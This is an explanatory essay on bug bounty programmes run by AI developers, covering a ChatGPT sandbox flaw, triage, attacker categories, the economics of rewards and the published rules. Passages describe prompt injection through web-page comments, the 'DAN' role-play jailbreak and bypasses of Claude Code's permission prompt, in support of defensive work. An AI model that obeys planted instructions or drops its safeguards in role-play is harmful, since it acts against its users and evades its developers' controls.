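# Bug bounties for AI developers' own systems, and the security risk from attackers who use capable models

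## What a bug bounty is and what an AI developer has to protect

A bug bounty, or vulnerability reward programme, is a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws that meet published rules. The rules set the programme's scope, which is the systems it covers, the types of flaw it pays for, and its exclusions. Software companies ran bounties long before AI developers did. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opened one in April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles submissions and payments for its clients (OpenAI, 2023). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its programme through a similar company, HackerOne.

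### The life of one report

In October 2026 the security company Parameter reported that an attacker could read a ChatGPT user's private conversations if the user opened a shared link. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* describes the mechanism. ChatGPT can preview a web page whose code appears in a chat. Because the page may contain any code, ChatGPT runs the preview in a sandbox, a separate frame under a different web address, which should keep the code from reaching the main page. Parameter's shared chat also contained an interactive graph, and ChatGPT loaded an outside component, MathLive, into the main page to draw it. MathLive has an on-screen keyboard that accepted messages from any sender, so the preview could send it code. The keyboard put that code into the main page, where the browser ran it as if it belonged to ChatGPT.

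Parameter built an exploit, which is working code or input that turns a flaw into unauthorised access or action. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), the first version needed the victim to press the preview button, and a later one worked as soon as the link opened. Parameter ran both only between accounts it controlled. An exploit made only to demonstrate a flaw is called a proof of concept. Anthropic requires a working one and asks researchers to do no more than the minimum needed to prove the flaw. The practical reason is that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers make the fix, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Until that fix exists, the flaw is a zero-day.

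Parameter submitted its report on 18 October. OpenAI's staff reproduced the attack during triage, the process of checking, grading and routing incoming reports. Anthropic pays nothing for a report that its staff cannot reproduce. When two people report the same flaw, it pays only for the earliest reproducible report and treats later ones as duplicates, regardless of their quality.

Triage is harder for AI products than for most software, because a model can invent convincing evidence of a breach. In May 2025, a researcher who writes as requilence sent OpenAI an encrypted report about a model that had answered a speech recording with what looked like another person's data. He received an automatic acknowledgement, wrote again in June, and published a warning in July after getting no reply from a human. OpenAI then explained that the system had truncated the recording without an error message,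 so the model had received an empty input and made up a reply. No data had leaked, and the researcher apologised. A prompt reply might have prevented the public warning.

The severity grade reflects the harm a flaw allows and sets the range of the reward. OpenAI starts from Bugcrowd's taxonomy, which runs from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational and unpaid), and reserves the right to change a report's grade. On 21 October it raised Parameter's report from P2 to P1. By 26 October the web version of ChatGPT blocked the attack. OpenAI paid $5,000, which the software developer Simon Willison thought might be low for a flaw with this reach.

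Parameter published its findings on 28 October. Researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, keeping the details private until the developer has a fix or agrees to publication. OpenAI aims to give that permission within 90 days of receiving a report, and here the whole process took ten days. But MathLive's maintainers didn't release a corrected version until 31 October. Going by these dates, the method was public for three days before a corrected release was available to other websites that relied on the component's default settings. A bounty is an arrangement between a researcher and one developer, and the developer's suppliers may be on a different schedule.

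Parameter also reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against real users, but this is weak reassurance because an outside company cannot search OpenAI's logs. Not every fixed flaw enters the public record. Security workers track flaws by CVE number, which identifies an entry in a shared international catalogue, but OpenAI (2025) generally assigns these numbers to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. The public therefore often depends on the finder to publish an account of a flaw in a hosted chatbot.

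A researcher who probes someone else's systems also risks legal action. Both developers therefore offer safe harbour, a promise not to take such action against people who follow the rules. The promise has conditions. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, and both companies withdraw protection from anyone who attaches threats to a report.

### Disclosure policies, penetration tests and red teams

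An organisation can accept reports without paying for them. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out where to send reports and what conduct the organisation will tolerate. It may offer finders credit, but it doesn't promise payment. Early in 2023, two researchers reported flaws that could let attackers take over ChatGPT accounts, and one of them then bypassed OpenAI's fix and helped its staff correct it. SecurityWeek reported that neither was paid, because OpenAI did not yet have a bounty programme.

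OpenAI now has both a disclosure policy and a bug bounty. The policy treats the bounty as a separate programme, and the contact file on OpenAI's website lists an email address beside the Bugcrowd page. In practice, OpenAI has not always kept the two separate. The security company Tenable asked OpenAI for a contact in December 2024. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, OpenAI directed it to Bugcrowd three times within about a week, the last time after Tenable had explained that it could not use that platform.

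For a penetration test, the developer chooses a firm, agrees the targets and dates, and pays whether or not the testers find anything. It can also give the testers source code or internal access that it would never offer to the public. A bounty has no end date, and the developer doesn't choose who takes part. It pays only for results, so it can't tell whether a month without reports means that its systems are secure or that researchers have lost interest. A developer can use both methods at once. *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI had brought in a firm called Cathedral to test its systems alongside the open bounty.

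In red teaming, testers start from an adversary's goal and combine any methods that help them reach it. OpenAI describes hiring outside experts to try to get past all of its defences, as a determined and well-resourced attacker would. AI developers also use "red teaming" to mean trying to draw harmful output from a model, a different activity that may involve no intrusion.

### What an attacker could take

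An AI developer's most valuable single asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, called them the "crown jewels" because they condense all the data, research and computing that went into training. The computing alone reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only machines to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights themselves. After a theft, the developer can no longer monitor what the copy does, refuse a request or withdraw access, and no later fix can undo the loss.

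An AI developer also has to protect its training code and research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines such secrets as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computing, data and engineers to use it. Secrets are also harder to guard than weights, because weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few secured servers, while someone may be able to pass on a good idea in a short conversation.

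A leak of users' conversations mainly harms the users, who may have typed in medical details or a company's plans. The developer can fix the vulnerability afterwards, but the attacker will still have the information. An attacker can do more harm if the assistant is connected to other accounts. If it has access to a person's email or can change a code repository, whoever controls it can send messages in the person's name or insert malicious code into software that other people will install.

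Computing capacity is a target in its own right. An intruder who controls a developer's machines can run models at the developer's expense and may take capacity away from paying customers. Stolen weights and training methods are also of little use without computing capacity, which many thieves would lack.

Finally, the developer has to protect its safeguards, which are the training that makes a model refuse some requests, the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and the checks that keep out banned customers. Someone who defeats them gets forbidden help from the developer's own service. If that help is dangerous enough, the damage can be as serious as from stolen weights, but the developer keeps some control because it can see the traffic, close the account and change the filter.

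### Three kinds of flaw

Parameter found an ordinary software flaw in an AI product. A component failed to check who had sent a message. The maintainers added the check, and anyone can replay the old attack to confirm that it now fails.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, to make the model act against its user's interests. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data* (2025) describes a simple form demonstrated by researchers at Tenable. The attacker writes instructions in the comment section of a web page, and ChatGPT carries them out when a user asks it to summarise the page. The user may not notice. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) lists the theft of private information among the possible results.

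In a jailbreak, the user finds an input that makes the model produce what its safeguards should block. The best-known early example is "DAN", a prompt in which the user asks the model to play a character with no rules, so that it will produce, for example, malicious code it would otherwise refuse to write.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary bounty because, it says, model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This reasoning has merit, since no single line of code makes a model accept the DAN prompt. The behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and a filter that catches one wording may miss a paraphrase, a translation or a request split over several messages. Further training may block more of these variations, but it can also make the model refuse legitimate users, since a security worker and a criminal may ask for the same code.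 The developer also can't confirm a fix by replaying the reported prompt, because its failure is little evidence that other prompts will fail.

But most of this also applies to prompt injection, and OpenAI (2026) pays for that in a separate safety bounty if the planted text hijacks a user's agent (a model that takes actions, such as browsing or sending mail) at least 50% of the time. A percentage makes sense here because a model, unlike a program with a missing check, may obey the same text on one occasion and ignore it on the next. Unlike a jailbreak, an injection often needs an ordinary flaw to do its damage. Tenable's researchers, for example, could disguise malicious links because ChatGPT treated every address at bing.com as safe, and engineers can correct that rule without first teaching the model to ignore hostile text. Injection also harms a user who trusted the product, whereas a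 user who writes a jailbreak gets what he wanted. So fixability only partly explains which attacks OpenAI pays for. The company also makes exceptions for some jailbreaks, occasionally offering private bounties on subjects such as biological risk.

### Who the attackers are

How much protection these assets need depends on who attacks them. RAND sorted attacks on AI developers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, after interviewing 32 experts in security and AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026.

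| Category | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
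| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

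The categories grade operations, so one state can mount both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND treats them as thresholds along a continuum, each including the capacities of those below it. OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. An employee has far less money and skill than a syndicate but is already inside the organisation, and RAND grouped the two because robust defence against either costs about the same.

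RAND also listed 38 routes to a model's weights, many of which don't involve software, such as bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and armed break-in. A bounty cannot do much about these, and Anthropic's programme excludes social engineering, physical intrusion and compromises that involve an insider. Outside researchers can find flawed programs, careless configurations and exposed passwords. Finding these is still useful, because the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted on research secrets judged that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigurations.

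The definitions are based on how many people, weeks and dollars an attacker has, and capable models may change how much an attacker can do with them. If a model can do the work of several experienced professionals, one person with an OC2 budget could attempt what used to take an OC3 team. That person would still lack an intelligence service's legal cover and access to communications networks, so the change should matter most in the lower categories. RAND cautioned in 2024 that its ratings of what each category could do applied only to that time.

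OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* claims that agents can already run long cyber operations on open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot monitor or withdraw. OpenAI co-founder Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026 that models increasingly automate parts of real attacks and make old security gaps easier to find. These are the judgements of a company that builds such models, and they need checking against controlled tests and observed attacks. Researchers seeking rewards can also use the same tools as attackers. The question is what a bug bounty can do for an AI developer whose attackers can rent a strong model by the hour, or download one and use it without oversight.

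## Why a developer pays outsiders: the economics

An AI developer's own security engineers can read code that outsiders never see, but no company can hire every kind of expert. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which covers the Chromium and Firefox browsers, describes this limit as a disadvantage against attackers, because anyone can attack a public product and different attackers know different techniques. A bounty gives the developer access to a similarly varied group of outsiders.

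### What the developer gets for its money

There is some evidence that the variety of researchers matters as well as their number. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of rewarded flaws rose slightly faster than the number of researchers, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. This is a correlation, and programmes with more flaws may simply attract more people. Any one researcher found only a limited number of flaws in a given programme. Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that each person has little left to find after finding the flaws that their particular skills and habits of thought can reveal. If so, hiring the best researcher does not replace having many different ones.

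A bounty pays only for results, so researchers are not paid for searches that find nothing. In *When computer hackers turn out to be the good guys*, a bounty hunter named Shah told UNSW BusinessThink that he took eight hours to get into an internal network at PayPal and earned $1,500 for it. He said a hunter could also spend many hours and find nothing.

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared paying bounties with hiring staff. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for its Chrome browser, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. Flaws reported through the programmes made up 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost a little over $190,000 a year, which Finifter and colleagues thought compared favourably with the cost of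 full-time security researchers. The cost was low partly because the typical recipient received only one reward and so earned very little.

Such comparisons can also leave out much of the developer's own cost. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites an estimate that the average public programme on HackerOne and Bugcrowd cost $85,000 a year and uncovered 156 distinct flaws. That estimate excluded platform fees, programme management and staff time spent sifting reports. Sifting could be the largest cost for a programme that receives many bad reports.

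Developers also pay because someone who finds a flaw could instead sell it or use it. Other buyers often offer more than a bounty does. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites the 2024 price list of Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, which offered $5–7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome. But these prices are for exclusive, working attacks on phones, browsers and messaging apps, and most flaws in a chatbot's website would not qualify. Competing offers for those flaws are more likely to come from someone who wants the data they expose.

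Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, has suggested that hackers do weigh such offers. Flaws in banks are easier to turn into money than flaws in social networks, which mostly yield login details of little resale value. Consistent with this, Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in other industries. The median programme received four. The estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance, and banks may also be harder to break into. An AI developer that stores millions of private conversations may resemble a bank or a hospital more than a social network in how easily attackers can profit from its flaws.

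Developers give simpler reasons for paying. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it wrote that flaws can emerge in any complex technology and that it was offering cash "to incentivize testing and as a token of our appreciation". In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 to encourage high-impact research, and predicted that its adversaries would become "more tenacious, numerous and persistent". Neither announcement mentions a black market, though a larger reward also makes honest reporting more attractive to someone tempted to sell a flaw.

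### The researcher's calculation

Suppose a researcher cares only about money. Let p be the chance that a search produces a valid find, d the chance that the find is a duplicate, R the reward, and c the cost of the search in time and computing. Searching pays if

p(1 − d)R ≥ c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search has a one-in-ten chance of producing a valid find, 40% of valid finds are duplicates, which earn nothing, and the reward is $10,000. The expected reward is 0.1 × 0.6 × $10,000, or $600. If the search takes 40 hours and the researcher values an hour at $50, it costs $2,000 and isn't worth starting. If an AI model does most of the searching and cuts the cost to $300, the researcher can expect to gain $300. But everyone else can rent the same model, and as more people search, more of their finds are duplicates.

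| Situation (invented numbers) | p | d | R | c | Expected reward | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by hand | 0.1 | 0.4 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $600 | −$1,400 |
| Search with AI, few others doing so | 0.1 | 0.4 | $10,000 | $300 | $600 | $300 |
| Search with AI, everyone doing so | 0.1 | 0.7 | $10,000 | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| The same, after the developer doubles the reward | 0.1 | 0.85 | $20,000 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

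New searchers stop arriving when d reaches 1 − c/(pR), because beyond that point they would lose money. With a $10,000 reward, this happens at d = 0.7, and the developer receives an average of 3.3 reports of each distinct flaw. If it doubles the reward, more people join until d reaches 0.85, and the average rises to 6.7. The developer gets more searching, and probably earlier reports, but it also has to read twice as many reports per flaw.

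For simplicity, the table keeps p fixed. A better model may raise the chance of a find, and that chance falls over a long programme as the easy flaws run out. The duplicate rate may also rise faster than the number of searchers, because people who give similar instructions to the same model may find the same flaws. The crowd that Maillart and colleagues studied was useful because its members thought differently. Even before AI tools spread, a surge of new researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic produced a disproportionate rise in valid duplicates, according to research by Zrahia and others that Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) cite in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*.

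How far c has fallen depends on which work is counted. Pesoli and colleagues used Anthropic's figures for a search with its Mythos Preview model, in which a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, the model and its tools cost at most $417 to $833 per finding. These figures exclude the cost of confirming that a finding is real. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assumed that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, which adds $255 to $2,545 per confirmed vulnerability. This is a sensitivity check, not a measurement, but it suggests that checking can cost as much as searching.

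A researcher can avoid this cost by sending unchecked output and leaving the developer to check it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a report costs $5 to generate and has a 0.2% chance of being valid. With d at 0.7 and a $10,000 reward, the expected payment is $6, so sending the report is profitable on average. The developer then has to read about 500 reports for each valid one. At the lowest review cost that Pesoli and colleagues assume, half an hour at $100 an hour, this takes $25,000 of staff time, and most of the valid reports will still be duplicates.

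Requiring a working proof of concept shifts the work of checking back to the researcher. Pesoli and colleagues expect programmes to go further and reward reports that include a reliable reproduction, a test and guidance on the fix, rather than bare suspicions. This seems right, because producing these takes effort that still distinguishes one report from another when everybody can generate suspicions easily.

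### What a duplicate is worth to an attacker

The researcher's formula contains 1 − d because a developer pays only the first finder. But an attacker who finds a flaw that a researcher has already reported can still use it until the developer fixes it. Searching is worthwhile for an attacker roughly when pV ≥ c, where V is the value of what they can take in that time. If V is also $10,000 and the other invented numbers stay the same, the attacker still expects to gain $700 per search when the researcher's expected gain has fallen to zero. Cheap AI search can therefore leave researchers no better off while making attacks more profitable.

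A quick fix reduces V. In Sridhar and Ng's data from 2014 to 2020, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days. Slow fixes also discourage researchers, because the longer a flaw stays open, the more likely they are to submit duplicate reports, which earn nothing. Duplicates can still help the developer, because two independent reports in the same week suggest that attackers can find the flaw too, which is a reason to fix it sooner.

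*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models the search for flaws as a race between researchers and attackers. A software vendor first sets its bounties, and both groups then decide how hard to search. According to Oyama and colleagues, who build on this work, the model shows that a higher bounty for severe flaws makes researchers more likely to find them first and attackers less likely. They also report its finding that a vendor with well-chosen bounties earns more than one with no programme. The model counts damage only when an attacker finds a flaw first, so it omits the harm an attacker can do with a flaw that has been reported to the developer but not yet fixed.

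Oyama and colleagues added two costs to the model, the vendor's cost of triage and researchers' cost of complying with rules meant to deter bad reports, such as proof-of-concept requirements, deposits and caps on submissions. Attackers don't submit reports, so the rules don't affect them directly. In the main numerical example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9, while the number of attackers stays at ten. If triage is free, the vendor's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3 units because attackers find bugs first more often. If triage is expensive enough, the saving on reports outweighs the extra damage. A vendor that adjusts its bounty after the change never gains from the rules in this example, since it could have reduced the number of researchers by paying less.

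The loss grows with the harm a breach would do. With free triage, raising the damage per breach from 30 units to 100 raises the loss from 1.2 units to 11, partly because the researchers leave altogether at the higher level. An AI developer that could lose its model weights has a lot at stake, so it should be careful about rules that drive away good researchers. It may not notice the problem, because the remaining researchers have fewer rivals and each succeeds more often. Figures such as the average reward per active researcher therefore improve while the programme finds less.

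These results show how the incentives work, but a particular developer can't use them to decide what to do. Oyama and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and their model contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules. It also assumes that researchers and attackers are looking for the same flaws. In RAND's data on zero-days, which Oyama and colleagues discuss, the overlap was less than 1% over 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. If the overlap is as small as the 90-day figure in the time a developer takes to fix a flaw, a bounty removes few of the flaws that attackers would have used. This is a guess, but capable models could increase the overlap if both sides use them in similar ways.

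### How researchers respond to higher pay

Economists measure the response to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. Sridhar and Ng estimated it from more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes and got between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median. A 10% rise in rewards would therefore bring only 1–2% more valid reports. They concluded that many researchers work largely for experience, reputation or altruism, motives that the formula above leaves out. They warned that the estimate was probably too low because they had no data on how severe the flaws were.

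Google raised its rewards in July 2024. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. The average payment per flaw rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, and the number of flaws rose by 37%, from about 35 a month to 48. This gives an elasticity of 0.21, close to Sridhar and Ng's result. For flaws of high or critical severity, the elasticity was 0.24.

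The response was much stronger for flaws in Google's most sensitive systems, where the maximum reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010. The elasticity was 7.2, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 32. The interval is wide because these flaws are rare, and the increase was about three flaws a month. For reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional in quality, the estimate was 1.3, but the interval of 0.4 to 5.4 includes a fairly weak response. Google programmes that kept their rewards unchanged showed no significant rise in high-value flaws, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation.

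Wang and colleagues think that two groups produced this pattern. Most participants come across flaws while using Google's products and report them if the reward is worth the trouble of writing them up. A larger reward makes little difference to them. Professionals choose their targets by the size of the reward. The number of newcomers each month barely changed after the increase, but a small group of them was far more productive than earlier newcomers. Experienced researchers also turned towards the most sensitive systems. This is an argument for AI developers to concentrate money on the systems they most need to protect instead of raising every reward.

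Developers may also be competing for the same few professionals. Sridhar and Ng cite a figure that the top 7% of hackers make nearly 40% of valid submissions. Maillart and colleagues found that a researcher's expected payoff from a programme falls with each bug they find, because the chance of finding another drops faster than the rewards rise, so it makes sense to move to a new programme. In their data, each new launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports a month at an existing programme. Sridhar and Ng objected that the causation might run the other way, since companies may join a platform when its programmes are doing well. To correct for this, they used publicised data breaches to predict when companies would join, and found that new programmes had no significant effect on reports to existing ones. They cautioned that this could change if the number of programmes outgrew the supply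 of researchers.

Researchers found that bug bounty programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.6 fewer a month than those at the 25th. An AI developer that keeps releasing new products should be less affected, because new code brings new flaws.

All of these measurements describe people working mostly by hand. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly to exclude the effect of AI tools. People have limited time, so they can only search so much more when rewards rise. Someone who runs models can pay for more searches as long as each one is profitable, so raising rewards may now increase the number of reports, both valuable and worthless, by more than these measurements show.

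### Bounties in place of security staff

Katie Moussouris, who started bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon, is a prominent critic of how companies use them. In Dark Reading's *Why Bug-Bounty Programs Are Failing Everyone*, she argues that every bug is a symptom of an underlying problem in a company's security. If a company pays for a report and fixes only that bug, the underlying problem remains and outsiders will keep finding similar bugs. She thinks bounties should bring in the complex flaws that ordinary security work misses, not the easy ones that a company's own staff should have caught. Red Canary's *Mythos, AI paranoia and the bug bounty frontier* (2026) reports her opinion that most organisations aren't ready for a bounty.

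The main reply, from Maillart and colleagues, is that outsiders complement employees. They discuss Uber, which used its bounty programme to find people to hire. Hiring makes sense if one good researcher can stand in for many others, but the paper's data suggest that each researcher soon runs out of bugs to find in any one programme. A developer that hired its best outsiders would still need new ones. OpenAI's 2025 announcement fits this view. The company raised its top bounty while recruiting security engineers, and it described continuous attack exercises by an outside firm, SpecterOps.

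The reply shows that a fixed team can't find everything, but it doesn't fully answer Moussouris, who objects to companies neglecting the work such a team does well. Sridhar and Ng tried to test a related claim of hers, that only large companies have the resources to trace bugs back to flaws in their processes. They reasoned that if she were right, large companies would receive fewer reports as their software improved, but they found a tiny effect in the opposite direction. This is weak evidence against her, because large companies also have more software to attack. Wang and colleagues leave open the more direct question of whether outsiders find flaws that Google's own staff and tools would have missed.

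Bounties might also draw security staff away from their jobs. Shah, the hunter who broke into PayPal's network, could make more money from bounties and had done nothing else for a year. His case seems unusual, since Finifter and colleagues concluded that hunting for browser flaws typically didn't pay as well as a full-time job, and Sridhar and Ng describe most researchers as part-timers, over a quarter of them full-time students. The risk is greater at the top of the profession, where a single report can earn $100,000. AI tools could increase this risk if they let one skilled person search many companies' systems at once, though the resulting competition would also make a larger share of reports duplicates.

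In Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, Moussouris adds that AI finds and reports bugs more easily than it writes and tests patches. This strengthens her case for in-house staff, because when AI makes searching easier, a bounty can bring in reports faster than the developer's engineers can fix the flaws. Any attacker who finds one of those flaws can exploit it until it is fixed.

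## The published rules: what is in scope and what it pays

A developer that receives more reports than it can check or fix can change its rules to pay more for the findings it most needs, ask for better proof, or stop paying for some kinds of flaw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made different choices.

| Programme and date of the terms | What it pays for | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, April 2023 | Flaws in products and infrastructure | $200 to $20,000 |
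| OpenAI security bounty, March 2025 | The same | Ceiling of $100,000 for exceptional critical flaws |
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | The same, with bonuses for report quality, loyalty and priority targets | Critical flaws in core products up to $30,000; exceptional ones up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Up to $7,500 |
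| Anthropic bug bounty, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | $100 to $10,000 at launch |
| Google abuse programme, March 2025 | Harmful use of product features, including AI features | $100 to $13,337 |
| Google AI programme, October 2025 | Flaws in AI products, in three product tiers | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

### OpenAI's rewards and bonuses

OpenAI's maximum reward has always been much higher than its ordinary payments. OpenAI's April 2023 announcement, *Bug Bounty Program*, offered $200 for low-severity findings and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones, but its early Bugcrowd page listed a range of $200 to $6,500 for a single flaw. The reward also depended on the target. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI set separate reward tiers for ChatGPT, its API (the interface through which other companies'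 software uses the models), API keys, its research organisation and "third-party corporate targets". Only flaws in some of these targets could earn the full $20,000.

The March 2025 maximum of $100,000 applied only to what OpenAI called "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". OpenAI also ran short promotions for particular types of flaw. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, one offered $400 to $13,000 for access control flaws, double the ordinary range.

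Ordinary rewards rose on 2 November 2026. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of OpenAI's ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the API or the coding agent Codex, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base ceiling for exceptional flaws stayed at $100,000, and three bonuses can raise it:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

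According to Punto Informatico, the 1.30 factor is for a flaw in a recently released feature, and one of the 1.15 factors is for a high-quality report. The remaining bonus goes to researchers in the top loyalty tier, called 31337 (hackers' spelling of "elite"). Punto Informatico doesn't give its size, but dividing the total by the other factors leaves 1.15. The bonuses multiply, since adding them would give only $160,000.

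Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports another of OpenAI's examples, in which the reward for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure is $30,000 multiplied by the same three factors. The totals in both examples are illustrations, and OpenAI had not paid either when it published them.

The new-feature bonus accounts for $39,675 of the highest reward, more than either of the other bonuses. This makes sense because a new feature has had the least testing, and the sooner an outsider finds a flaw, the less time an attacker has to exploit it. The case for the loyalty bonus is weaker. It gives researchers a reason to stay, but the data of Maillart and colleagues suggest that a programme gains a lot from people who haven't searched it yet. Without the loyalty bonus, a newcomer would get $149,500 for the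 flaw that earns a veteran $171,925.

The increase in ordinary rewards may have a modest effect. Wang and colleagues measured an overall elasticity of about 0.2 at Google, which implies that a fourfold increase would bring OpenAI roughly 60% more valid reports. This estimate is rough because Google's average payment less than tripled and most people were still searching for bugs by hand.

OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for. It also promised to make up the difference for anyone it had paid less than the new rate in the previous 30 days. Parameter's $5,000 award appears to fall within that period. The promise gives researchers less reason to delay reporting a flaw when they expect rewards to rise soon.

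### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic opened its programme to the public in May 2026 with rewards from $100 to $10,000. The amount depends on the flaw's severity, graded on four levels, and on whether the affected asset is core or non-core. The programme differs from OpenAI's mainly in its conditions.

OpenAI pays extra for flaws in new features, but Anthropic treats any feature that it releases as a beta or research preview as non-core for the first month, so flaws in it earn less. Anthropic may expect to find many of the early flaws itself and not want to pay the full price for them. The rule could also encourage researchers to delay their reports, which would leave flaws open to attackers for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw earns $2,000 as a non-core find and $5,000 as a core one. A researcher who finds it on the day of release earns more on average by waiting a month,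 unless there is more than a 60% chance that someone else reports it or Anthropic fixes it first.

Anthropic doesn't ban AI tools, but it may close false or theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI as "Not Applicable". Anthropic requires a working proof of concept, while OpenAI pays a 15% bonus for a good demonstration. A bonus of that size does little to deter people from sending unchecked output in bulk, because they still collect the full base reward if one report turns out to be valid.

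If several flaws have one underlying cause, Anthropic pays one bounty for all of them. This prevents a researcher from collecting ten bounties for a single programming mistake, but it also means that a researcher who has found one flaw has no financial reason to look for the others. The developer's own staff have to find the rest, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. Moussouris accuses companies of neglecting this kind of work.

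Anthropic's notes on Claude Code, its coding agent, raise a similar problem. Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command, and researchers had found ways to bypass this step. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic said it was working on a general fix and would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Paying repeatedly for a weakness that engineers are already removing would waste money. But while the work continues, researchers have little reason to search for new bypasses, and attackers can still use any they find.

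Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that only leads it to add a security warning to its documentation, or for one about a flaw that another company has to fix after Anthropic passes on the details. Parameter's ChatGPT attack relied on a flaw in MathLive, an outside component. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the reward for a similar find might depend on which company fixed the flaw, even though the harm to users would be the same.

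### Google's distinction between flaws and abuse

The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often part of a useful feature. For example, an app might let people import their contacts to see which friends use it. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use this feature to build a large database of users. Google would want to keep the feature but know that the limit was missing.

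The rules applied this approach to AI products by basing eligibility on who was harmed. Google accepted reports of prompt injections that victims couldn't see and that changed their accounts or assets. It rejected jailbreaks in which users produced bad content in their own sessions. It also accepted reports of attackers tampering with training data, but only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data, so a wrong answer that only misled the victim would not qualify.

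Google set each reward by rating the attack's impact and probability as high, medium or low. A report of an attack rated high on both could earn $13,337, while one rated low on both earned only a credit in Google's hall of fame. A report of an attack with high impact but low probability earned $1,337. This is reasonable because it still rewards people for reporting serious flaws that few attackers could exploit.

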